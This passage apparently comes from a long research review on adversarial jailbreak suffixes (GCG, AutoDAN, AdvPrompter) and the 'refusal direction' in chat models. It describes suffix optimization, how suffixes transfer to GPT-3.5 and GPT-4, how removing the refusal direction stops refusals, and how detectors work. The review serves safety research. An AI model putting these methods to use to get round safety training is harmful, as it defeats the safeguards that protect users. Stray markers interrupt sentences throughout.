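AutoDAN did much worse on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the same weight on compliance, its suffixes got the model to answer only 11% of new requests, about the same as GCG. Raising the weight increased this to 35%, but average perplexity rose from 225 to 769. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to give up some readability on this model. So the most readable suffixes come from attacks on a model with weak safety training, which makes them a less reliable guide to how stronger safety training fails.

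### Strategies that resemble human ones

Many of the suffixes found on Vicuna used strategies familiar from jailbreaks written by people. This is notable because the search started from nothing and its score did not mention any strategy. (A genetic method by Liu and colleagues, also called AutoDAN, starts from hand-written jailbreaks, so a resemblance there would be unsurprising.)

Zhu and colleagues sorted their examples into two groups, using Wei and colleagues' two explanations for why safety training fails. Some suffixes moved the request into an unusual setting, such as a fictional world, another language or a piece of code, which Zhu and colleagues see as mismatched generalization. Others gave detailed instructions about the form of the answer, such as following a template or quoting from a book. Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of these suffixes to competing objectives, because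 refusing would mean ignoring many explicit instructions.

The paper takes the comparison with human jailbreaks no further. It prints five examples across the two groups and doesn't report what share of all the suffixes fits either one. No one unaware of the categories sorted the suffixes independently.

The full texts also fit the labels less well than the shortened versions in the main table. The role-play suffix places the request in an imaginary future city, then adds an editor's note forbidding the encouragement of illegal activity and a reply that accepts the note and asks for a harmless location instead. Taken literally, the note and reply should make the model less willing to comply. The formatting suffix refers to a "previous answer" that does not exist. Both suffixes read like pieces of a chat log, and Vicuna was trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT. Some of those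 conversations may have contained jailbreaks, so the search could have recovered human strategies that the model had memorized.

### Transfer

Readable suffixes worked on new requests more often than unreadable ones when the search optimized them on few requests. After optimization on a single request, AutoDAN's readable suffixes worked on 77.6% of new requests to Vicuna, compared with 44.0% for GCG's unreadable ones.

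AutoDAN's readable suffixes also worked better than GCG's on commercial models. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna alone and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which screens both prompts and answers. GPT-3.5 complied in 66.1% of cases when the suffix came from AutoDAN and 16.7% when it came from GCG. For GPT-4, the figures were 29.4% and zero. Azure's prompt filter doesn't explain the gap, since it let through 90.0% of the GCG prompts and only 79.4% of the readable ones.

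These rates are probably too high, because the judge only checked whether an answer began with a known phrase of refusal. To test this judge, Zhu and colleagues had two of the authors label 200 answers from each model, using a separate batch of AutoDAN suffixes:

| Model | Success by opening phrase | Success by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 23.5% | 10.5% |

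GPT-4 often started to comply with a request and then switched to something harmless. If the same error applies to the main experiment, GPT-4's true rate would be roughly half the reported 29.4%. The advantage over GCG on GPT-3.5 is too large for this error to explain, and GCG's figure is probably inflated as well.

A later experiment suggests that fluency does not guarantee broad transfer. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) optimized one fairly fluent prompt on three small open models, including Vicuna, and it worked on about 90% of new requests to each of them, as judged by GPT-4o. It also worked on 69% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 12% to 15% for three versions of GPT-4 and 3% for Llama-3-8B. In both studies, the prompts transferred best to GPT-3.5, the commercial model that Vicuna most resembles.

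### Whether the wording names the weakness

Two observations support the view that readable prompts work through the strategies they appear to use. First, an automated search and human jailbreakers seem to arrive at similar strategies independently, which would be a strange coincidence if the strategies were irrelevant. Second, readable suffixes optimized on one request generalize better than unreadable ones, as we would expect if they rely on something that many prompts and models share. Models interpret a fictional setting in much the same way, whereas a GCG string may exploit a quirk of one model. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that readable prompts could help explain why jailbreaks transfer.

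The objection is that the wording reflects what a language model scores as plausible text. *AdvPrompter*, by Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), is a clear example. They trained a second language model to write a suffix for each harmful request, again rewarding both compliance and fluency. The suffixes resembled human jailbreaks, for example by presenting a request as part of a lecture, and the researchers stress that this happened without human guidance. But the model that wrote the suffixes had already learnt from a large amount of human text, and the fluency score also came from a pretrained model, so it is not surprising that the suffixes sounded human.

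Requiring fluency restricts the search to familiar kinds of strings, which may leave less room to exploit quirks of a single request. This could improve generalization even if the text's particular meaning had no effect, so better generalization does not show that the meaning matters.

Thompson and Sklar also found that text can score as fluent under a model without making sense to people. When they scored fluency using only the model under attack, the search produced nonsense with a perplexity of 17.6, or repeated the same token many times. Averaging the score over several models and penalizing repetition helped. But long prompts that started from random tokens could still end up as patches of English, French and Japanese that were fluent individually but not together.

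*ADAPT* (2026) reports a related result for prompts optimized to activate a chosen model component as strongly as possible, rather than to jailbreak the model. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change how interpretable people found the prompts, although a different search method produced more interpretable ones. So a low perplexity score is poor evidence that a prompt has a meaning worth analyzing.

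### Which parts of a readable prompt do the work

Thompson and Sklar's prompt had a long, dreamlike passage before the request and a shorter, garbled set of formatting instructions after it. They removed each part in turn to see how much it mattered. Llama-2 answered 90% of new requests with both parts, 43% without the passage, and 1% without the instructions.

The dreamlike passage is the most conspicuous part of the prompt, and it contributes to the attack. But it contains nothing like an argument for complying, and Thompson and Sklar say they are unsure how to interpret it. A reader who tried to infer the model's weakness from this passage would probably be mistaken.

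The formatting instructions look more informative. Zhao and colleagues found that a suffix producing structured points also stopped many refusals, and AutoDAN's suffixes often specify a format. But Thompson and Sklar's search pushed the model to imitate a copy of itself fine-tuned to comply, and they suspect that the instructions reflect that copy's preferred format. More generally, the target answers in these searches tend to open like a step-by-step guide, so words about format may echo the target, as the fragment about "Sure" did in the original GCG work.

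They also give a reason to distrust such echoes. When they optimized only for an agreeable opening, the search often put part of that opening into the prompt, which led the model to repeat it. Llama-2 would then produce the opening and refuse anyway, so the readable part of the prompt explained only how the answer began.

### An experiment that could settle it

Suppose a suffix sets each request in a story and works on 80% of requests. If it works because of the story, paraphrases of the suffix should also work on many of those requests. A suffix with the same style and length but a different story should do much worse, unless any story would work. If the suffix instead works because of its exact tokens, the paraphrases should fail, just as an unreadable prompt usually fails when someone replaces a few of its tokens.

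The harmful request has to stay the same throughout, because rewording it can change whether a model refuses. Each suffix also needs several paraphrases, since one failure could be due to chance. A more demanding version would give people only the label, such as "fictional setting", and ask them to write new prompts from it. If those prompts worked, that would show that the label has predictive value, which sorting finished prompts into categories cannot show.

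Success rates don't show which components of a model a suffix affects, but measuring activations could. A researcher could run the original suffix, its paraphrases and an unreadable suffix on the same requests and check whether they all change the same components. If the paraphrases worked but acted on different components, the original wording would be an unreliable guide to how the suffix works.

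Zhu and colleagues left paraphrasing defences to future work. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) comes closest to the paraphrase test. It describes fluent suffixes averaging about three tokens and tests them against defences that include paraphrasing. According to the paper, these short phrases work through their meaning, so paraphrasing preserves the attack, whereas it destroys an unreadable string.

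That result is only weak evidence that the readable suffixes work through their meaning. The unreadable suffixes were 20 tokens long, so the two kinds differed in length as well as fluency, and a paraphrase can change little in a three-token phrase. Paraphrasing defences also normally rewrite the request along with the suffix. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that keeps the request unchanged and measures activations for each version.

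### The statistical trace of an optimized prompt

Even without that experiment, researchers can ask whether readable attack prompts are ordinary text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked at the model's uncertainty as it reads a prompt. At each position $t$, the entropy of the model's prediction is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

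where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is close to zero when one token is almost certain to come next and large when many are plausible. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on how probable the tokens that actually appeared were.

Their detector first takes the median entropy over the system prompt, which the chat provider controls, as a baseline $\hat\mu$, and estimates the normal spread $\hat\sigma$ around it. It then reads the user's message one token at a time and keeps a running total that can never fall below zero:

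$$W_t = \max\Big(0,\; W_{t-1} + \frac{H_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\Big)$$

Brief jumps in entropy soon cancel out, while a sustained rise accumulates until the total crosses a threshold and the detector raises an alarm.

The entropy detector was tested on 1,012 attack prompts from five methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, and on 1,012 harmless questions and instructions chosen to have a similar range of perplexity. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack prompt above a random harmless one. Across six open models, overall perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing, as the matching was meant to ensure. The entropy detector scored between 0.82 and 0.91. On Llama-2-7B, every alarm it raised on an attack prompt came after the suffix had begun.

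So optimized suffixes seem to leave a trace even when the prompt's average perplexity is normal. This may be because of how the searches work. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that where entropy is high, an attacker can choose from more plausible tokens without losing fluency, and AutoDAN's compliance term has the most influence at those positions. If this is right, the trace comes from the search process and is not specific evidence about refusal.

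The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the scores pool fluent attacks with 200 GCG suffixes, which are easier to spot. For the fluent methods, the running total rose more slowly and varied more between prompts. A simpler detector that looks for the most surprising stretch of text did fairly well, and it beat the entropy detector on Vicuna-7B. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without data from one attack method and then tested on that method, the entropy detector's advantage over the simpler one disappeared.

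Entropy may not be essential either. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of each token's surprise (its negative log-probability) scored 0.92, against 0.88 for entropy. This total can grow because a text is surprising or because it is long. The harmless prompts matched the attacks in perplexity but not deliberately in length, and an attack prompt contains a whole request plus a suffix, so some of the separation may come from length. The timing of the alarms does not rule this out, since the suffix comes last.

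The benchmark also lacks the controls that matter most here, which are harmless requests with ordinary, fluent additions and jailbreaks written by people. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of attacks that rely on meaning, and the detector flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. If the entropy detector also failed to flag prompts like these, the trace would be a sign of optimization rather than of jailbreaking in general.

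Paraphrasing could show whether this statistical trace is related to the attack's dependence on exact wording. A person who rewrote an optimized suffix in their own words would probably remove most of the marks left by the search. If the rewritten version still worked but no longer triggered the detector, the attack would depend on the suffix's meaning, and the trace would be a by-product. If the rewrite removed the trace and also stopped the attack from working, it would seem much more likely that the attack depended on specific wording rather than on what the text means.

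## The refusal direction, and a suffix that suppresses it

The wording of an attack prompt, readable or not, gives only indirect evidence about how the prompt stops a refusal. Measuring the model as it reads the prompt is more direct, but a researcher has to know what to look for among thousands of numbers at every token and layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in these numbers that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, then checked how an adversarial suffix affects it in one of them.

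### Finding the direction

An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is an arrow in that space. Many interpretability researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, with an activation lying further along a concept's direction when the concept is more strongly present.

Arditi and colleagues searched for an arrow that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and two similar collections, and on 128 everyday instructions from a public set called Alpaca. At each layer $l$ and each template token $i$ after the request, they averaged the activations $x$ over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

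$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This gives a candidate for every pairing of a layer and a template token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so it has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on them. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only represent the word "I" that opens "I cannot", and removing it would block that word without changing the decision to refuse. For nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last template token,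 where the model computes the first word of its answer.

The procedure selects a direction for its effect on refusal. The main tests used new requests to check that this effect holds outside the selection set. They don't show that any difference of averages would have the same effect.

### Removing it and adding it

To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues subtracted from each activation the part that lies along it:

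$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one. If $\hat{r}$ were (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ were (5, 10), their dot product would be 11. Subtracting 11 times $\hat{r}$ from $x$ would leave (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along $\hat{r}$. The subtraction doesn't change the part of $x$ at right angles to $\hat{r}$. They did this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could add the direction back. For the opposite test, they added $r$ to every token's activation, but only at the layer $r$ came from.

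The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in the JailbreakBench benchmark, and removing the direction largely stopped the refusals. Llama-3-8B used a refusal phrase in 95% of its answers before the removal and 1% after. Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that detects harmful text, rated 97% of its answers safe before and 15% after. Adding the direction led models to refuse harmless instructions from a set of 100. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

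Two checks make it unlikely that the models stopped refusing because the intervention damaged them. On five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the models lost less than one point on average. With the direction removed, Llama-3-8B could also still write out a stock refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, so the intervention had not simply prevented it from producing those words. However, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

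The direction's control over refusal is also incomplete in at least one model family. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction under that prompt and tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a trained classifier for judging answers. Llama-2 7B answered only 23% of the requests and the 70B model 4%, while Qwen-7B answered 76% under the same system prompt. The researchers suspect that Llama-2 responds more strongly to system instructions in general, but whatever the reason, something other than this direction was keeping Llama-2 from complying.

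The method takes little compute. Other researchers have since used the refusal direction to predict which suffixes transfer, and have trained models to keep refusing after that direction is removed.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested whether GCG's search for an agreeable opening also weakens the refusal direction. They ran GCG on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models, to produce 100 suffixes, each optimized for a single AdvBench request. They then studied the one suffix that worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

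They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random string of the same length, to control for the possibility that any extra text might dilute the signal. At every layer, they compared the activation at the last token with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity was high both for the request alone and with a random string, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to roughly the level of harmless requests.

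Arditi and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. Each attention head adds its own vector to the running total, so they could measure how far that vector points along the refusal direction. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests and found that these heads contributed much less with the suffix in place. When computing their output at the last token, these heads normally attend mostly to the request. With the suffix, they attended to the suffix instead, and the random strings did not cause the same shift.

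The suffix seems to change whether the attention heads that normally carry information from the request's tokens to the last token still pick it up. It can't alter what the model has computed on the request's tokens.

The evidence is stronger for some steps in this account than for others. The tests on 13 models show that refusal depends on the direction. The links from the suffix and the heads to the direction rest on measurements with a good control but no intervention. Arditi and colleagues did not force the heads to attend to the request again, or add the direction back while the suffix was present, to see whether refusals returned. Either experiment would have tested causation, as activation patching does.

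The larger weakness is that the study covers only one suffix in one model. The 128 requests give a reliable average for that suffix, but no information about others. The suffix was also unusual because it was the one in 100 that worked broadly, and the more typical suffixes that work on a single request may act through a different mechanism. Arditi and colleagues would have preferred to study more suffixes and models, but they found it hard to get suffixes that worked across both requests and models. They say their analysis is not a comprehensive account of how suffixes work.

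### Suffixes optimized against the direction itself

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, a search for suffixes that suppress it should produce good jailbreaks. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. They kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but changed its score. Instead of an agreeable opening, the new score rewards a small projection onto the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had published for this model.

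They tried five versions of the score. The narrowest measured the projection at one layer and one token. Another used the same place but rewarded a negative projection instead of one close to zero. Two more covered either all tokens at one layer or all layers at one token, and the broadest covered every layer and every token. Each search produced one suffix, which they tested on harmful requests held out from the search. They scored the answers by looking for refusal phrases, with Llama Guard, and with HarmBench's classifier:

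| Method | No refusal phrase | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One layer, one token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Same place, negative projection | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| One layer, all tokens | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| All layers, one token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers, all tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed internally | 98% | 54% | 62% |

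By the phrase count, the broadest score nearly matches internal removal. By HarmBench's count the suffix barely works at all, at 1% against 62%.

Part of this comes from the phrase count. With no suffix, 39% of Llama-2's answers contained none of the listed phrases, although neither classifier found any answer harmful. The model must often decline in other words or reply innocuously. Even internal removal drops from 98% to 62% when HarmBench scores the answers. But lenient counting can't explain why the two methods are so far apart when the same strict classifier scores both.

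A weak search might explain why the suffixes aimed at the refusal direction failed. Cakar and colleagues ran every search for a small number of steps, a fraction of what they used in another experiment in the same paper. Plain GCG scored zero with HarmBench's judge here, although Zou and colleagues had got the same model to answer 84% of new requests. They used a different judge, but Arditi and colleagues quote HarmBench's own result for GCG suffixes optimized on many requests, which was 20% on Llama-2-7B. Since the search failed even with a known attack, it can't show that the new objective fails, and the suffixes aimed at the direction may have suppressed it only partly. The paper reports success rates but not how far each suffix lowered the projection on the test requests. If the projection had fallen to the level of harmless requests and the model still gave no harmful answers, then suppressing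 the direction from the prompt would not be enough.

It might not be. Removing the direction inside the model leaves the prompt unchanged, while a suffix adds noise that the model also has to make sense of. GCG's target restates the request to keep a suffix from simply cancelling it. The new score has no target, so it doesn't reward answering the question. A model could then avoid its usual refusal phrases by going off topic, which would explain why counting those phrases gives a high success rate while both classifiers find little harm.

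Another problem with the broad scores is that they average the projection over all tokens, including the request's tokens, which the suffix can't affect. The search can lower the average only through the suffix and template tokens, and making the suffix tokens neutral may do little to lower the projection at the final token, where the answer begins.

Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it in one place, and that the model therefore spreads its safety representations across the computation. Alternatively, they note, a broader score may work better because it gives the search more information. The phrase count supports their ranking, as does Llama Guard, at 9% for the broadest score and 6% for the narrowest. HarmBench reverses the order, with 1% for the broadest and 4% for the narrowest. Neither classifier's ordering means much, because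 the rates are low and there is only one suffix per method.

Their other experiment compared models of different sizes. They attacked four models from Google's Gemma 3 family with a faster search of their own, which rewards an agreeable opening, as GCG does, and does not use the refusal direction. The share of answers without refusal phrases was 100% for the model with 270 million parameters, 58% for 1 billion, 34% for 4 billion and zero for 12 billion. They did not test the 27-billion version. They think the decline may be a sign that larger models represent safety in more distributed ways.

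These results don't isolate the effect of model size. The paper measured success only by checking for refusal phrases, so the smallest model scored 100% even though the optimization had made its output incoherent. The paper also gives no rate for Gemma without a suffix. If that rate were close to Llama-2's 39%, the 34% on the 4-billion-parameter model would be no better than no attack. The models may also differ in safety training, and a search of fixed length may be too short for a harder target. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma 3's large vocabulary makes the search harder too, but all four models share that vocabulary, so it can't explain the differences among them.

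Cakar and colleagues also did not measure any activations in Gemma 3. They claim in their abstract that larger models resist both suffix attacks and attacks on activations, but they tested attacks on activations only in Llama-2-7B. The best evidence on this question comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing the refusal direction stopped refusals in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters.

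### More than one direction

Removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, but other directions may matter too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left harmless answers unchanged.

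They did this for seven models of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The new directions stopped refusals about as well as the difference of averages and had smaller side effects. On average, TruthfulQA scores dropped 40% less. This suggests that the original direction mixes refusal with something else that separates harmful from harmless requests in the data. The original method can also be fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B, only one candidate direction passed the filter that Arditi and colleagues had used.

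Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They searched for $N$ arrows $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another such that any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two arrows, this region is a wedge, and with three it is a cone with three edges. The weights can't be negative, because moving backwards along one arrow would work against refusal. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. The worst directions in a cone became much less effective as dimensions were added, so there is no sharp upper limit on the number of dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance had clearly degraded by the fifth dimension.

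Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have longer activations, which leave more room for separate directions. An activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. This result comes closer than the Gemma 3 experiment to showing that refusal is more spread out in bigger models, because the researchers measured refusal inside the models, but it covers only one model family, up to 14 billion parameters.

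The directions in a cone might still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference of averages, the difference of averages still weakened in later layers, because layers mix their inputs in non-linear ways. They therefore set a stricter condition, calling two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other equally present in the activations at every layer they checked.

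Under this condition they still found several directions that control refusal. Each was weaker than the last, but removing any of them worked significantly better than removing a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions worked better than removing any one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of averages. Removing several differences of averages taken from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions contribute to refusal in different ways.

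They also tested whether a prompt can affect these directions, or whether only editing activations can. They ran GCG with its usual target, an agreeable opening, and added a loss term that rewards suppressing the strongest independent direction. The suffixes considerably reduced that direction's presence and got 36% of harmful requests answered, about as many as removing the direction internally did. This suggests that a prompt can jailbreak a model by suppressing the direction, but the usual target was still in the loss and may have produced the jailbreaks by itself. It would have helped to run plain GCG under the same conditions and to measure how the suffixes affected the original direction.

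Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof that one such direction can be found, and the later work doesn't contradict that. Their title suggests the stronger claim that refusal runs through a single channel, which now looks wrong. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that their own search may have missed mechanisms that work very differently, because they optimized all their directions towards the same target answers, which they generated by intervening on the difference of averages.

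Measuring only one direction may miss part of a suffix's effect. In Qwen 1.8B, the one suffix tested lowered activation along the difference-of-averages direction to the level seen on harmless prompts. Another suffix might barely affect activation along that direction and work through an independent one instead. A researcher who tracked only the first direction would then wrongly conclude that the suffix worked without affecting any refusal direction.

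### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, but they concede that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. One of their results suggests that it represents harm. They measured the direction in four base models and found it strongly present on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones, much as in the chat versions. Safety training apparently connected an existing direction to refusal.

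Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a chat model has separate representations of whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied suffixes that impose a format.) They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last template token in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

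Harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers can't tell the two representations apart, so they used the exceptions. These are harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, such as questions that happen to contain words like "strangle". For each activation $h$, they computed

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

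where each $\mu$ is the average activation of a typical group. A positive score means that the activation lies closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the message, harmful requests scored as harmful even when the model went on to answer them, and harmless requests scored as harmless even when it refused them. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused.

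The template tokens therefore seem to matter for turning a judgement into a refusal. Consistent with this, all three models refused less often when those tokens were missing from the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of the message, in the same way as the refusal direction. On Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, though the harmfulness direction was much less reliable at this on Llama-2 and Qwen2.

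To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

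This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm. "No" is close to a refusal, so a direction that makes refusals likely may make the model answer "no" regardless of its judgement of harm. The refusal direction also responds to harmful requests in base models, which have no refusals to represent. This is hard to reconcile with a clean split between harm and refusal. The same direction may carry information about harm before safety training and a decision afterwards, or the last template token in a chat model may carry some of both.

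Zhao and colleagues computed harmfulness and refusal scores for three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, requests rewritten with persuasive arguments, and templates wrapped around the request. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative, meaning the model represented the request as harmless. Suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. A classifier using only the harmfulness score flagged 91% to 100% of successful suffix attacks, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of successful persuasive ones.

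The suffix result is informative because the harmfulness score is measured at the last token of the user's message, which belongs to the suffix. The optimized text could therefore have changed the score, but mostly did not change it enough to make the request score as harmless. A high score on the request's own tokens would prove nothing, because the suffix comes after them and cannot affect them.

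This may also resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues point out. Earlier work by Andy Zou and different co-authors found that adversarial suffixes barely change a model's representation of harm, whereas Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal direction almost vanish. Both findings can be right if models represent harm and refusal separately.

The results fit better with a failure between two stages, in which the model recognizes harm while reading the message but the tokens just before the answer never receive that information, than with either of the two accounts of why safety training fails. Under mismatched generalization, an odd string should keep the model from registering harm, but the harmfulness scores suggest that the model does register it. Under competing objectives, the refusal should begin and then be overridden by something stronger, but in Qwen 1.8B the signal at the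 last token looked like that of a harmless request, as though the refusal had hardly begun.

The attention measurements that support this come from Qwen 1.8B, but the harmfulness scores come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the answer lacked a refusal phrase. By the same measure, unmodified Llama-2 had a 39% success rate in the experiments of Cakar and colleagues. In some of the suffix attacks that Zhao and colleagues counted as successful, the model may have neither refused nor helped, and a high harmfulness score would be much less surprising in those cases.

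## How a suffix takes over the last tokens before the answer

If a model detects harm while reading a message and then fails to refuse, the failure occurs in the few tokens between the message and the answer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) counts about six of these tokens, including the first tokens of the thinking section in reasoning models. These template tokens are the same in every conversation, so any information they carry about a particular request must reach them through attention.

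*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations on the template tokens that open the assistant's turn clearly separate harmful from harmless text in many families of chat models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. When the researchers inserted the same tokens again partway through an answer, the separation became clearer the longer the answer had run. So even after a model has started to comply, its activations can still show that the text is harmful, and the template tokens are a good place to detect this.

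Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how an adversarial suffix interferes at this point. They call the effect hijacking, meaning that the suffix supplies most of what attention writes into the last template tokens and the harmful request supplies little.

### Suffixes of very uneven strength

They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B and tried each one on their 741 harmful instructions. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions (about 15), and the most universal worked on between 20% and 60% (roughly 150 to 445). All of the suffixes came from the same search, which scores them on whether they produce an agreeable opening and doesn't otherwise reward universality. A good explanation of the attack should therefore also account for why some suffixes work on many more instructions than others.

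The 1,200 suffixes provide less independent evidence than 1,200 separate runs of the search would. They come from 300 runs, because the researchers also kept strings from intermediate steps. GCG replaces one token at a time, so two strings from the same run may share much of their text.

### Cutting the route and restoring it

A suffix can influence an answer by two routes. The template tokens can draw information from the suffix before the answer starts, which affects the first word directly. Each token of the answer can also attend to the suffix while the model is writing, bypassing the template.

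A suffix could influence the answer directly or through the template tokens just before it, and attention knockout can separate these two routes. Ben-Tov and colleagues took successful attacks and blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix, while the answer tokens could still attend to it. Most of the attacks then failed, so the direct route was usually not enough to sustain them. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow because it operates in the last few tokens before the model starts to write.

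The attack still depended on the route when the researchers repeated the knockout with the agreeable opening already prefilled. The first knockout could have caused refusals merely by preventing the model from opening with "Sure", because the model computes its first word at the last template token and GCG optimizes the suffix to make that word agreeable. With the opening prefilled, the model no longer needed the suffix to produce it. At least in this model, the suffix therefore seems to do something that prefilling does not. Its effect on the template tokens seems to continue to matter after the opening words, presumably because later tokens attend to the template tokens.

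A knockout can also stop an attack by damaging the model, so the researchers ran the experiment in reverse as well, using activation patching. They copied the template tokens' activations from successful attacks into failed ones, and the failed attacks then worked. Damage to the model would not explain this result. Together, the two interventions come closer to showing a cause than the measurements of Arditi and colleagues, who observed the shift in attention but did not intervene on it.

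### Measuring the takeover

Knockout shows that a route matters, but not how much of the information it carries comes from the suffix. Attention weights can be a misleading measure of this because they leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 10, the first adds a vector of length 0.09 and the second adds one of length 1, so the token with the smaller weight contributes about eleven times as much.

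The dominance score that Ben-Tov and colleagues use avoids this problem by comparing what the tokens actually add. At a given layer, let $y_j$ be the vector that token $j$ contributes to the last template token, after weighting and summed over all the heads. The total attention output is $Y = \sum_j y_j$, and the part that comes from a group of tokens $S$, such as the suffix, is $Y_S = \sum_{j \in S} y_j$. The dominance of the group is

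$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{Y \cdot Y}$$

If the total is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), their dot product is 12. Dividing by the total's dot product with itself, 16, gives the suffix a score of 0.75. The remaining tokens must have contributed (1, −1), so their score is 0.25. The scores of all the groups always add up to 1. The suffix's contribution of 1 in the second coordinate doesn't count toward its score because the other tokens cancelled it.

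A score can also exceed 1 when the other tokens contribute a smaller amount in the opposite direction. If the suffix contributed (6, 0) and everything else (−2, 0), the total would again be (4, 0), but the suffix would score 1.5 and the rest −0.5.

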